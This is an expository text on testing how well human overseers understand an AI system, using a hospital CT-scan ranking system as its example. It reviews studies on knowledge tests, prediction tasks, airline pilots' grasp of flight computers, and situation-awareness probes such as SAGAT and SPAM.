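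Deep comprehension with shallow enabledness is what psychologists call inert knowledge, which a person has but doesn't use. Buschmeier and colleagues collect several explanations for it. A person may see no benefit in using the knowledge, lack practice, or not recognise when it applies. Any of these could explain why the overseer recites the validation limits in the exam and then reads "contrast: yes" without questioning it. Practice might help with the last two, but it wouldn't do much if she has given up because her department ignores her re-rankings.

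People can also perform a task well without being able to explain how. Native English speakers know when to say "I am reading" and when to say "I read", but many couldn't explain the choice. As a skill becomes automatic, the person may find it harder to put the underlying knowledge into words, so a written exam can underrate an experienced overseer. Buschmeier and colleagues therefore suggest giving people a task and then asking them how and why they did it. They also argue that questions about facts can't assess understanding, which shows when people have to use what they know in unfamiliar situations. High scores on factual questions do seem insufficient to show understanding, but low scores are still informative, because an overseer who has never heard of the validation limits can't reason from them.

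Their article is conceptual, but in *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) ran an experiment that scored recall and application separately, though not in Bloom's terms. An AI system predicted house prices, and 160 participants learned how it did so from explanations that gave each feature a dollar value, such as $17,000 per bathroom. One group saw a single set of values for all houses, and another saw values specific to each house. The other two groups saw different values for small and large houses, one as two full sets and the other as one set with adjustments. In each of 30 trials, participants estimated the AI's prediction first without the explanation and then with it. At the end, they tried to recall the values.

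Recall of most of the values didn't differ significantly between the groups, but their predictions did. The main exception in recall was a constant that the explanation adds to every price. Without the explanation in view, participants who had learned the single set missed the AI's price by $270,100 on average, while the others missed it by $172,600, and the average house cost $589,800. A test of recall alone would not have shown most of this difference.

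The single set of values was also the least accurate description of the AI, so even perfect recall of it would have led to poor predictions. An overseer who learns a simplified rule perfectly can likewise make mistakes because the rule is inaccurate.

With the explanation in view, average errors fell to $145,100 for the single set and $66,000 for the others. The hospital should therefore test the overseer with the same aids she will have on shift.

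Another 336 people failed the screening, which checked whether they could interpret and use the explanations, so the results only describe people who could already do this. The participants also only had to predict the AI's estimates, not judge whether they were right. If the CT overseer predicts that the system will rank a child's scan thirtieth, she still has to decide whether that rank is correct.

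### Other ways to grade understanding of an AI system

In *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)*, Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo (2022) apply three levels of Bloom's taxonomy to counterfactual explanations. These explanations tell people what would have to change for an AI system to decide differently, such as how much more an applicant would have to earn to get a loan. At the knowledge level, users ask what the terms mean. At the comprehension level, they ask why the system produced its output, and at the application level, they ask how it would respond to a different input.

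This is a proposed experiment, without results from users. Its weakness is that it records whether users agree that an explanation was satisfactory and comprehensible. Suffian and colleagues themselves mention the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand something better than they do. If a novice is satisfied but a domain expert isn't, they treat the explanation as invalid. That helps catch bad explanations, but it doesn't show whether a novice has understood a good one.

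*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme by the education researchers Wiggins and McTighe that divides understanding into six facets: people who understand a topic can explain it, interpret it, apply it, take a critical perspective on it, empathise with others' values, and reflect on their own beliefs.

Schmude and colleagues explained to 30 people an algorithm intended to sort Austrian job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The participants then judged the algorithm's decisions about individual job-seekers and explained how it would treat another one. Nobody showed all six facets of understanding, but several people combined up to four in one answer. One argued that the algorithm rated an experienced older man too low, because staff shortages in sectors such as catering would lead employers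 to overlook his age. Overseers need this ability because recognizing a wrong output often requires knowledge from outside the system. Another participant called a classification fair because he had been "of the same opinion", which shows that people may agree with a system without much reasoning.

The number of facets a participant shows would make a poor score because it might reward talking more. Participants who heard the explanation in a conversation talked more and showed more of some facets. Schmude and colleagues also found that the scheme did not clearly separate understanding the algorithm from understanding the employment service that would use it. In the hospital, an overseer who knows the night shift but misreads the ranking needs different training from one who knows the software but has never worked nights.

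Some newer studies test people on new material. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested how well people understood AI explanations by asking about two credit applicants they hadn't seen before, so they couldn't look up the answers in the system. It separately collected their ratings of how easy the explanations were. *Transferable XAI* (2026) tested how well 222 participants understood, recalled and applied explanations, and whether they could relate what they learned in one domain to another. Explanations designed for transfer helped participants estimate the output of the AI's explanations more accurately. A hospital would need a similar test when the maker releases a new version of the CT system, because overseers have to know which of their old rules still hold.

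*Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses the six revised processes to classify what students write to an AI tutor. It counts a request to "write code that does X with my variables" as "apply", even though the tutor then does the applying. A request can therefore be classified at a higher level than the student can reach alone.

*Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues, 2026) splits each level of the taxonomy in two, one for working alone and one for working with AI. At the "understand" level, a person working alone explains an idea, while a person working with AI has to tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one and notice when she has taken an explanation from the AI without understanding it. The paper also adds a seventh level, orchestration, which covers deciding when to use AI and how far to trust it.

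They argue that people usually need to be able to do a task unaided to work well with AI on it, because they can't recognise errors in a subject they don't know. This is a reason for the hospital to have the overseer pick out urgent cases from referral notes without the ranking before testing her with it. But their framework is for people who use AI as a partner in their thinking, and one of its conditions for partnership is that the person normally accepts the AI's outputs without validating each one. That habit can become automation bias in an overseer.

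### Are the levels a true hierarchy?

If the levels formed a strict hierarchy, nobody could pass a question after failing a lower-level question about the same fact, so an overseer who passed the "evaluate" questions wouldn't have to answer the easier ones. Suppose 20 of 100 overseers handle the contrast scan correctly but can't say what the maker validated. Unless those 20 guessed or made careless slips, the levels don't form a strict hierarchy for that fact.

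Krathwohl doesn't defend the strict version. He points out that explaining, which belongs to "understand", is more complex than carrying out a familiar procedure, which belongs to "apply". He claims only that the centres of the six categories would probably still form a scale from simple to complex. He thinks the evidence would support this about as well as it supported the original order, and cites a chapter of the 2001 book for the studies. Even if the categories do form such a scale, one level need not be a prerequisite for the next.

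Buschmeier and colleagues add that the difficulty of a process depends on its object, since it is easier to "create" a sentence than a scientific article. Their example of native speakers who apply a rule they can't explain also contradicts the strict hierarchy. However, the researchers think such extreme cases are rare in complex tasks, where people need comprehension to act flexibly.

Jain and Samuel propose replacing the hierarchy with a network of connected skills. Ayodele and colleagues, who review the proposal, object that this weakens the basis for ordering a curriculum. Their objection is a good reason for teachers to keep the levels, but it isn't evidence that people's abilities develop in the order of the levels.

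The hospital should therefore score each level separately. An experienced radiographer might habitually move every contrast scan up without knowing anything about the validation. She would pass the "apply" question but fail the "remember" question. Her habit would protect patients for now, but if the maker later validated the system for contrast scans, she wouldn't know that the habit was no longer needed.

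### Learned knowledge and awareness on shift

The taxonomy resembles Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, since both run from simple to complex and include a form of comprehension. But the taxonomy classifies what a person has learned to do, while situation awareness is what a person grasps at a particular moment. When the overseer reads "age 6" on the screen, she is perceiving rather than remembering, because the information doesn't come from her long-term memory.

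The table below is an illustration of how the two can fit together, not an established scheme.

| Awareness level | What she grasps on shift | What she must have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The scan ranked thirtieth belongs to a six-year-old | To look up the age for low-ranked scans (apply, procedural) |
| 2. Comprehension | The rank says little about how urgent this scan is | To classify a scan as outside the validation and infer what follows (understand, conceptual) |
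| 3. Projection | The child will wait about three hours | To estimate a wait from the rank and the reading speed (apply, procedural) |

"Evaluate" doesn't correspond to any one row, because she may need all three kinds of awareness to judge whether the scan can stay where it is.

The distinction can help an assessor find out why an overseer missed a scan. Suppose the child's scan stayed in thirtieth place all night. In the morning, the assessor shows the overseer the record and asks what is important about it. If she sees nothing unusual, she probably needs to learn more about the validation. If she immediately mentions the child's age, she had the knowledge but may have lost track of the list, or her knowledge may have been inert. The assessor can't tell which from her answer, because the question drew her attention to the scan.

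## Testing knowledge of the system before duty

A missed scan is easier to investigate if the hospital tested the overseer's knowledge of the system before her first shift. If she could explain the system's limits during the test, ignorance is a less likely cause of the miss. But an assessor can't observe a person's mental model directly and has to infer it from answers, explanations, drawings or predictions, each of which can make her look better or worse informed than she is.

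### What airline pilots knew about their flight computer

An airliner's flight management system is a computer that can fly a programmed route and control climbs and descents in many modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well Boeing 737-300 pilots understood the system.

They began with a survey at one airline. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied, with an average of 944 hours on the aircraft. About 45 per cent agreed that the system still had modes and features they didn't understand. That figure may be too high, since pilots who had trouble with the system had more reason to reply. The survey's request for specific surprises was more useful. Pilots sent in 38 reports about how the system calculates a descent and 28 about mode changes they hadn't commanded. One crew had levelled off 2,000 feet lower than planned, at the request of air traffic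 control, without changing the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and had slowed from 280 to 190 knots by the time the crew began the descent themselves.

Next, Sarter observed ten crews who were training for the aircraft. They soon learned the standard operations, often as "recipes". In the later sessions, their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together.

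The third study was an experiment with 20 pilots: 14 had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training. Each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as co-pilot and air traffic controller. Sarter and Woods based the tasks and questions on problems from the first two studies, and asked most of the questions during quiet phases while the simulation kept running.

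Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had difficulty with each of seven other items, including how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left this step out, and one of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

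Nearly all these pilots would have passed a test of ordinary tasks. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots can work around features they don't understand, so they have little reason to learn more about them.

The experiment was small, and the observer scored it live. Sarter and Woods didn't videotape it because they thought that would have made it nearly impossible to recruit working pilots, so a second person could not check the scores. Describing an aborted takeoff is different from performing one. Two pilots said they would hold the throttles back by hand "just in case", which might have worked, but Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who didn't expect the throttles to move would actually do it.

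The hospital could follow the order of the three studies, first collecting reports of surprises from other users of the CT system, then watching new overseers learn it, and then writing questions about whatever confused them. Questions written from the manual alone would probably resemble the routine tasks that gave the pilots little trouble.

### Factual questions

The simplest method is to write a question for each fact on the list of requirements and mark the answers against a key. The list can easily get too technical. According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots don't need to know the underlying engineering, but they must know how the automation obtains information, what it controls and what targets it pursues. For the CT overseer, this means knowing whether the system reads the referral note or only the image, that it reorders the scans without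 altering them, and that it is meant to put bleeds first. She doesn't need to know how many layers its neural network has.

Questions with several right answers are harder to mark than they look. Sarter and Woods asked pilots how to leave the approach mode after the aircraft has locked on to the runway's guidance signals, which can be done in three ways. Three pilots knew all of them, and seven knew none. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. Six pilots, for instance, wrongly thought they could press the approach button again. If the assessor gives a point for each correct method and ignores the wrong ones, these seven outscore someone who says he has no idea. But they might try the wrong method first, at low altitude and with little time, whereas an overseer who knows that she doesn't know can ask someone. It would be better to record wrong beliefs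 separately from missing knowledge, and to offer "I don't know" as an answer so that people don't have to guess.

Guessing can greatly affect scores on short tests. A person who guesses every answer on a test of seven true-or-false questions has a 23 per cent chance of getting at least five right.

The wording of a question can also mislead people who know the answer. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, gave 48 people a seven-question test on an AI writing assistant. One item falsely stated that the assistant "does not rely on AI". Participants given the fuller explanation of the assistant did worse on this item than the others, although interviews confirmed that everyone knew it used AI. Rismani and colleagues suspect some participants missed the "not".

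### Explaining and drawing the system

The assessor can ask the overseer to explain to a new colleague how the system orders the scans and when she wouldn't rely on it, instead of asking her for single facts. Before hearing any answers, the assessor should list the claims a good explanation would contain and the misconceptions to watch for. Two people should then score each explanation independently.

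Raters can score free-form descriptions of a system quite consistently. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people describe an algorithm that ranked social media posts. Two researchers rated how well each description matched the real algorithm, from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match). Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

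The usual weakness of such explanations is vagueness. Many participants who couldn't find the rule listed several features without saying how the algorithm combined them. One mentioned views, retweets, the date, and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Some combination of these would fit almost any ranking, so the description is hard to disprove. A rater who gives a point for each correct feature will reward long lists. The assessor can ask a vague overseer to make a specific prediction: "These two scans differ only in the referral note. Which one will the system rank higher, and why?"

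Asking operators to explain their actions also favours people who talk well, but it can reveal when someone did the right thing without understanding why. For example, the pilot who disconnected the autothrottle out of habit would have passed a practical test.

A drawing can reveal beliefs that a person never puts into words. Sarter and Woods found that pilots treated two control panels of the flight management system as separate systems, although a value set on one could override a value entered on the other. They inferred this from how the pilots worked and talked, but asking the pilots to draw the panels and their connections might have shown it more directly.

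The CT overseer could get three cards labelled "ranking working", "analysis stalled" and "ranking off". The assessor asks her to draw an arrow for every possible change and write the cause on it. The correct drawing has four arrows: stalling, recovering, and switching off from either state. Suppose she draws all four but writes "automatic" on the arrow from "analysis stalled" to "ranking off". She would get full marks for the arrows, but she believes that a stalled system switches itself off, so she will take the message "List ready" as proof that it is working. The assessor therefore has to score the causes as well as the arrows.

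A missing arrow in an overseer's drawing may mean that she doesn't know about a change or just that she didn't think to draw it, and a perfect diagram may be one she memorised from the manual. The assessor should talk through the drawing with her before scoring it.

### Predicting what the system will do

The fourth method is to show the overseer new cases and ask what the system will do with them. Her answers are easy to score, because the assessor can run the system and compare them with its output. The score also doesn't depend on how well the overseer expresses herself.

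Popowski and colleagues used this method alongside the written descriptions. Each participant was assigned one of 25 ranking algorithms and saw a set of political posts, with highly ranked ones at the top and very low-ranked ones at the bottom. Participants then practised on pairs of new posts, choosing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning after each choice whether they were right. In the final test they did the same without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

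The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm's output well only if its concept came readily to mind, formed a single idea, and had the same meaning for the person as in the algorithm. Average accuracy was 85 per cent for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 per cent for the rest. Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict the output of a large language model that ranked posts by writing quality, but they did little better than chance with a simple algorithm that ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation.

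People whose description matched the algorithm completely predicted it with 97.5 per cent accuracy. For a strong but incomplete match the figure was 90 per cent, and for no match 55 per cent. So if someone can describe the rule correctly, she can nearly always apply it, at least when the pairs are as easy as these. (The pairs combined posts that the algorithm ranked very high with posts it ranked very low.)

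Some participants predicted the algorithm accurately without describing it correctly. Eight per cent, or about 100 people, were at least 80 per cent accurate even though their descriptions had little or nothing in common with the algorithm. Only 133 people gave descriptions that matched it strongly or completely. Even if all 133 also reached 80 per cent accuracy, about four in ten of the high scorers would still have had a largely mistaken idea of what they were predicting.

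They could do this because features of the posts were correlated. Posts with many likes also had many replies, retweets and views, and ranking by any of these gave the same answer for every pair in the likes condition. Less obviously related features also happened to coincide. Two people used the rule that posts 15, 16 or 17 days old ranked lower, and predicted almost perfectly an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns. Another reached 87 per cent accuracy by choosing the post with fewer words, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. These rules would probably have failed on a different set of posts.

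### Choosing cases that separate right models from wrong ones

A prediction test can distinguish two mental models only on cases where their predictions differ. If a wrong rule agrees with the right one on 85 per cent of cases, someone who applies the wrong rule perfectly will score 85 per cent. This was nearly the case in one of Popowski and colleagues' conditions, where ranking posts by low toxicity and ranking them by writing quality gave the same answer in 85 per cent of pairs.

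Suppose the CT system uses only the image, but the overseer believes it uses the referral note and prioritizes patients who have had a fall. There are four kinds of case.

| Bleed visible on the image | Fall in the referral note | What the system does | What she predicts | Does the case reveal her mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ranks it high | High | No |
| No | No | Ranks it low | Low | No |
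| Yes | No | Ranks it high | Low | Yes |
| No | Yes | Ranks it low | High | Yes |

If the assessor takes 20 scans from an ordinary night, 17 may belong to the first two rows, because falls often cause bleeds. The operator would score 85 per cent. If the assessor instead chooses five scans of each kind, the operator scores 50 per cent overall and zero on the ten scans that reveal her mistake. (These numbers are illustrative and assume that the system ranks these scans correctly.) Someone guessing has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting eight or more of those ten right. The assessor should therefore report the score on these ten separately instead of averaging it with the easy cases.

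To build such a test, the assessor needs to know which wrong beliefs are common. Earlier trainees' explanations and drawings are a good source, as are the surprises that users report. For each candidate case, the assessor writes down what the correct model and each wrong one predict, and keeps the cases where they differ. The overseer should give her prediction before she explains it, because asking about the referral note first would hint that it matters.

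This procedure only rules out the mistakes that the assessor has thought of. Real cases can't rule out some mistakes, because two features may always occur together in the hospital's records. The assessor could instead construct a case, for example by attaching a different referral note to the same image and running both versions through the system. If the two features never occur separately in practice, the mistaken belief may do no harm until a new version of the system or a change in the hospital's patients separates them.

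An operator who can predict how the system will rank a scan may still be unable to judge whether the rank is right. Popowski and colleagues note that detecting errors often requires some knowledge of an algorithm's internals, so their theory would need to be extended to cover it. An assessor can test slightly more than prediction by including scans of a kind not covered by the system's validation, such as a child's. The best answer may then be that the operator can't say how the system will rank the scan. The test should accept that answer and give credit for it, because always requiring a prediction trains people to be overconfident.

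### Errors that all go in one direction

Counting correct answers works when people predict only "high" or "low". When they predict an amount, their predictions may also tend to be too high or too low, and a test should measure this.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before talking to it, the participants predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and honesty. The researchers compared these predictions with scores they calculated from the language model's internal activity after it processed the instructions.

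The predictions were significantly off for 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. Participants expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than it scored, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). These errors were optimistic, but some others had little to do with optimism. The largest was that participants expected the chatbot to be much less serious than it scored. They also slightly overestimated how antisocial it would be.

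Yet the predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits. For example, participants who expected more empathy tended to have written instructions that produced higher empathy scores. They judged relative differences fairly well, even though they were wrong about the absolute level.

The same can happen to the CT overseer. If three scans will wait 60, 90 and 120 minutes and she predicts 20, 50 and 80, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 40 minutes too short. She would rank the scans correctly by waiting time but leave all of them too long. An assessor should therefore calculate the average of predicted minus actual values, here −40 minutes, as well as the correlation.

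The extent of people's optimism about chatbots is less clear. The "true" scores came from the model's internal activity, not from what the chatbot said in conversation. To check the scores, the researchers had another AI model write instructions calling for different levels of each trait. The scores followed the intended levels well for empathy but poorly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. So the finding that people overestimate factuality relies on the weakest measure. Karny and colleagues also say that converting participants' coarse ratings to the scale of the scores may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. The study gives good reason to test overseers for optimism, but it doesn't establish how much to expect.

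### Does better knowledge improve oversight?

Rismani and colleagues tested whether people who understand a system better also supervise it better. They randomly assigned 48 participants, who had little experience with AI writing assistants, to watch one of two videos. One explained how to use the assistant. The other also explained how it works, including that a language model generates suggestions and the system filters them before showing them. Everyone then had about 20 minutes to write a job cover letter. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake.

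The second group did better on the knowledge test overall, so the longer video had taught them something. They also found the assistant easier to use. But their finished letters contained more language errors per word, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions or how much they edited the suggestions, and human raters rated both groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

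Rismani and colleagues suggest that the extra knowledge may have led people to trust the system too much. This is plausible, since somebody who has just learned that the system filters its suggestions might assume that the filter catches bad grammar. They also suggest that the better-informed group concentrated on content and paid less attention to spelling. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, since people in both groups had noticed that suggestions contained errors.

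The evidence is too weak to conclude that knowledge makes oversight worse. The researchers' analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Native English speakers made up 67 per cent of the first group and 42 per cent of the second. The researchers found no sign that this explained the difference in accepted suggestions, but a modest effect would be easy to miss with 48 people. In their pilot study of eight people, the difference was reversed, with errors in 22 per cent of the suggestions accepted by the first group and 11 per cent of those accepted by the second.

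The experiment does show that people can score higher on a knowledge test without checking any better. That isn't too surprising given what the test covered, since knowing that a language model writes the suggestions doesn't help anyone identify the wrong ones. The CT overseer would probably benefit more from learning which scans the system tends to misrank than from learning how the neural network produces a rank. The hospital will have to test separately whether she catches planted errors.

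### Feeling that one understands

Asking overseers whether they understand the system is much easier than testing them, but riskier, as Karny and colleagues' experiment shows. Half of their participants saw a colourful chart of their chatbot's predicted traits before they talked to it. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and were keen to use it again. After the conversation, they also trusted their chatbot somewhat more than the other participants did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). However, they didn't revise their instructions more often, end up with a different kind of chatbot, or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour.

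Even that last result concerns a feeling. Participants made their trait predictions before they saw the chart, so the experiment can't show whether the chart made their predictions more accurate. The difference in trust is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the change in trust over the conversation didn't differ significantly between the groups.

An explanation may make people feel informed just because it looks like an explanation. Researchers call an explanation without useful content "placebic", by analogy with a sugar pill. An example is a message on the CT screen that reads "This scan is ranked thirtieth because the system's analysis gave it a lower priority." To test whether its training video teaches anything, the hospital could show some trainees a video of the same length that only sounds informative. If both groups rate their understanding equally highly, the ratings are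 no evidence that the real video works. If the group that watched the real video predicts the new cases better than the other group, it has learned something from the video.

Explanations with real content can also mislead people who apply them too widely. Suppose the screen highlights a bright area on one scan as the reason the scan ranked high. The overseer may conclude that bright areas always raise the rank, when the explanation covered only that scan. She would feel that she understood the system better, but her predictions might get worse. To check for this, the assessor can show her an explanation and then ask about a scan it doesn't apply to.

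Self-ratings are still useful if the assessor collects them alongside tested answers, because they can then expose overconfidence. Sarter and Woods consider overconfidence a particular risk when a device's interface gives poor feedback. The assessor can ask the overseer after each question how sure she is. Suppose she is certain about ten of her answers and only six are right. The four confident mistakes deserve the most attention in training, because she has no reason to check those answers or call anyone. If she had said she was unsure about those four, her score would be the same, but she would be safer to leave alone with the system.

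### General AI-literacy tests

The hospital may prefer to buy a general test of AI literacy, which covers topics like how AI systems learn from data and why they make mistakes. It would then not have to write its own test for every system it uses.

The pilot survey gives some reason to think that general knowledge carries over from one automated aircraft to another. Of the pilots with no earlier experience of a highly automated cockpit, 54 per cent said there were modes and features they didn't understand, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown another such aircraft. These are self-ratings, and the experienced pilots may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense that someone who has learned one flight computer finds the next one easier to learn.

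The same survey also shows that general knowledge can leave out details of a particular system. Pilots sent in 54 reports about a data-entry problem. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. No general course in cockpit automation would have told a pilot which format his computer accepted. Similarly, the CT overseer could know a great deal about machine learning without knowing that the maker left out contrast scans.

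Before relying on a general test, the hospital should check whether scores rise more among people who take the training than among people who don't, and whether they predict performance on the overseer's own task. A total score can hide why a test fails either check, so the hospital has to look at the results for each question. A question that nearly everyone answers correctly before the course can't measure learning. A test made up mostly of questions about chatbots might predict how well staff use a chatbot but reveal little about how well they handle a ranked list of scans. Radiology experience could also produce a misleading correlation if more experienced staff do better on both the literacy test and the scans. Comparing people with similar experience would reduce this problem.

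Unless a general test passes these checks, the hospital can reasonably use it to decide who needs an introductory course, but not who may oversee the CT system.

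## Probing awareness during simulated operation

An overseer who passes every knowledge test may still lose track of the list of scans during a night shift. An assessor can check for this by questioning her during a simulated shift. In a freeze probe, the assessor pauses the simulation and hides the displays, so she has to answer from memory. In a real-time probe, the work continues and she can look up the answer, so the main measure is how long she takes to respond.

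### Halting the simulation

The best-known freeze-probe method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which researchers have used mostly with fighter pilots. Endsley gives instructions for it in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). The hospital could adapt her instructions as follows.

1. Turn each row of the requirements list into a question whose answer the assessor can check.
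2. Build a simulated shift in which those questions matter. It should contain a few children's scans and some misleadingly low ranks, but also long stretches in which nothing is wrong.
3. Let the overseer practise. Three to five halts are usually enough for people to get used to the questions.
4. Halt the simulation at a moment she can't predict, and blank every display. She shouldn't talk to colleagues during the halt either.
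5. Ask a random selection of the questions, and resume after a fixed time whether or not she has finished.
6. Compare her answers with the true state of the list at the moment of the halt, and mark each one right or wrong.
7. Add up the results separately for each question or each level of awareness.

One halt might look like this, with illustrative values.

| Level | Question | True state | Accepted answer |
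|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many scans are waiting? | 38 | 34 to 42 |
| 1 | Are any of the waiting patients children? | Yes, one | Yes |
| 2 | Which waiting scans have a rank you can't rely on? | The child's scan and one with contrast | Both, and no others |
| 2 | Does any low rank conflict with the referral note? | Yes, for a man who fell downstairs | Yes, naming the right patient |
| 3 | If nobody intervenes, how long will the scan ranked thirtieth wait? | About three hours | Two and a half to three and a half hours |
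| 3 | If you switched the ranking off now, whose scan would come first? | The patient whose scan arrived earliest | That patient |

The computer running the simulation can supply most of the Level 1 answers. For the higher levels, Endsley suggests that an experienced observer with access to all the information decide the right answers. For waiting times, the assessor could also run a copy of the simulation forward without intervention and see what happens.

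Assessors need a tolerance for scoring answers that are close but not exact. Endsley, for example, would accept a speed estimate within 10 miles per hour of an aircraft's true speed. For the CT overseer, a sensible tolerance is the largest error that wouldn't change her decision. An error of 30 minutes matters little for a scan that will wait three hours, but a great deal for one that will wait 40 minutes. The assessor should set the tolerance before seeing any answers, or they will be tempted to widen it for a colleague they like.

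Endsley encourages people to guess, because operators also rely on experience and default assumptions when they make real decisions. She counts an unanswered question as wrong. The advice for knowledge tests is the opposite, because "I don't know" is a useful answer there. A drawback of guessing is that someone who remembers nothing will still get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

Endsley's informal rule is to run the simulation for three to five minutes before the first halt, so that people can form a picture of the situation, and to leave at least a minute between halts. Within those limits, the times should be random, because if every halt follows an alarm, people notice and prepare for the questions. Some random halts will occur when nothing important is happening, so the assessor may want to analyse busy and quiet moments separately.

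Endsley reports no ill effects from halting the simulation three times in a 15-minute trial or from halting it for two minutes. People could still recall the situation after five minutes. In the same volume, Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe tests in a simulated nuclear control room with 12 questions at each halt and, in one scenario, 13 halts.

Drawing questions at random from the full set prevents people from preparing for them. It also avoids giving hints, since an assessor who asked only about the most urgent matters would be telling the overseer where to look when the simulation resumes. The assessor can include a particular question at every halt, but should mix it with random ones. Otherwise, if the repeated question is about children's scans, for example, the overseer may start watching for those at the expense of everything else, and a better score on that question won't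 mean that her overall awareness has improved.

The assessor should also ask about things that are absent from the simulated situation, to see whether operators report them anyway. Collier and Follesø's method, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), applies this idea in its scoring. Operators say whether a measurement such as a water level has risen, fallen or stayed the same. With 35 measurements and three time frames (past, present and future), there are 105 possible questions. An operator scores a hit by reporting a real change, a miss by overlooking one, and a false alarm by reporting a change that didn't happen. An operator who suspects trouble everywhere will have few misses but many false alarms, and counting only the detected changes would hide those false alarms.

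**Scoring by relevance.** *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems* (Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson, 2003) reviews nine awareness measures for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One of its criticisms of SAGAT is that the method treats all aircraft as equally important. SALSA, a German variant, addresses this by having an expert watch a replay and judge which items were relevant at the time. Only correct answers about those items count. This partly meets Sarter and Woods's complaint that a piece of data's importance depends on the context. The overseer would lose no marks for forgetting the age of a healthy adult near the bottom of a short list. But the expert judges relevance after the fact, and should do so without knowing how the overseer answered.

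### Mistakes that spoil the test

Saving all the questions for the end of the shift avoids the halts, which may themselves disturb the work, but it tests what the overseer knows at the end rather than what she knew during the shift. An overseer who lost track of the list at 2 a.m. and recovered by 3 can describe it accurately at the end. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues also warn in *Situation Awareness Measurement* that people forget the periods when their awareness was low, and that their later reports tend to reflect how well the task went. If no patient came to harm in the simulation, the overseer may sincerely remember knowing about the child's scan all along.

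A wrong answer shouldn't count against the overseer if the display gave her no way of knowing the right one, as with the stalled analysis. If a screen stays on during a halt, the assessor can't tell whether a correct answer reflects what she already knew or what she just read. Pooling all the answers into one percentage loses most of the information the halts were meant to collect.

### Scoring one overseer's answers

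Suppose the overseer works through a simulated shift with four halts and answers six questions at each, two per level, for a total of eight answers per level. Again, all results are illustrative.

| Level | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| 2. Comprehension | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| 3. Projection | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| All levels pooled | 15 of 24 | 63% |

A colleague who got five right at every level would have the same pooled score of 63 per cent, but the two probably need different help. The first overseer seems to see what is on the list but has trouble predicting what will happen next, so she might benefit from practice in estimating waiting times. The colleague overlooks more of the basic facts, and that practice won't help him with a scan he hasn't noticed.

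The Level 3 questions she got wrong may suggest why her score was low. If all five were about waiting times, she may be misjudging how fast the radiologists read. If they were about the effects of switching the ranking off, she may never have learned what order the list reverts to, which is a gap in her knowledge more than in her awareness. The Level 3 questions may also be harder than the others. If experienced overseers also get only about 40 per cent of them right, her 38 per cent is unremarkable.

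Eight answers per level are too few for a precise estimate. Her three correct answers out of eight give a 95 per cent confidence interval for her true success rate of about 9 to 76 per cent. The large gap between Levels 1 and 3 could also be due to chance. If she were equally good at both and got ten of those 16 answers right, a gap of four or more would still appear about 12 per cent of the time. These figures understate the uncertainty because they treat the answers as independent, whereas overlooking one child's scan could cause her to get several questions wrong at the same halt.

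Endsley's guideline for comparing designs is 30 to 60 answers per question for each design. If the assessor has three questions for each level and draws two at each halt, each question comes up in two-thirds of halts on average. One overseer would need 45 halts to answer a question 30 times, while twelve overseers with four halts each would give 32 answers per question. If they did this with both the old display and a new one, the hospital could reasonably compare the displays, but it still couldn't say much about any one overseer. For an individual, four halts are best used to decide what to look at next.

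### Asking while the work continues

Francis Durso and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the best-known real-time probe. They reasoned that awareness often consists of knowing where to find information. Air traffic controllers don't have to memorise an aircraft's call sign if they can find it the moment they need it, so a test that blanks the screen and asks them to recite it would underestimate their awareness.

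In the procedure Jeannot and colleagues describe, the controller's telephone rings during the simulation. When the controller picks up, the researcher reads out a question and starts a timer. The simulation keeps running and all the information stays visible. The researcher usually asks for a comparison, such as which of two aircraft is lower, rather than an exact altitude.

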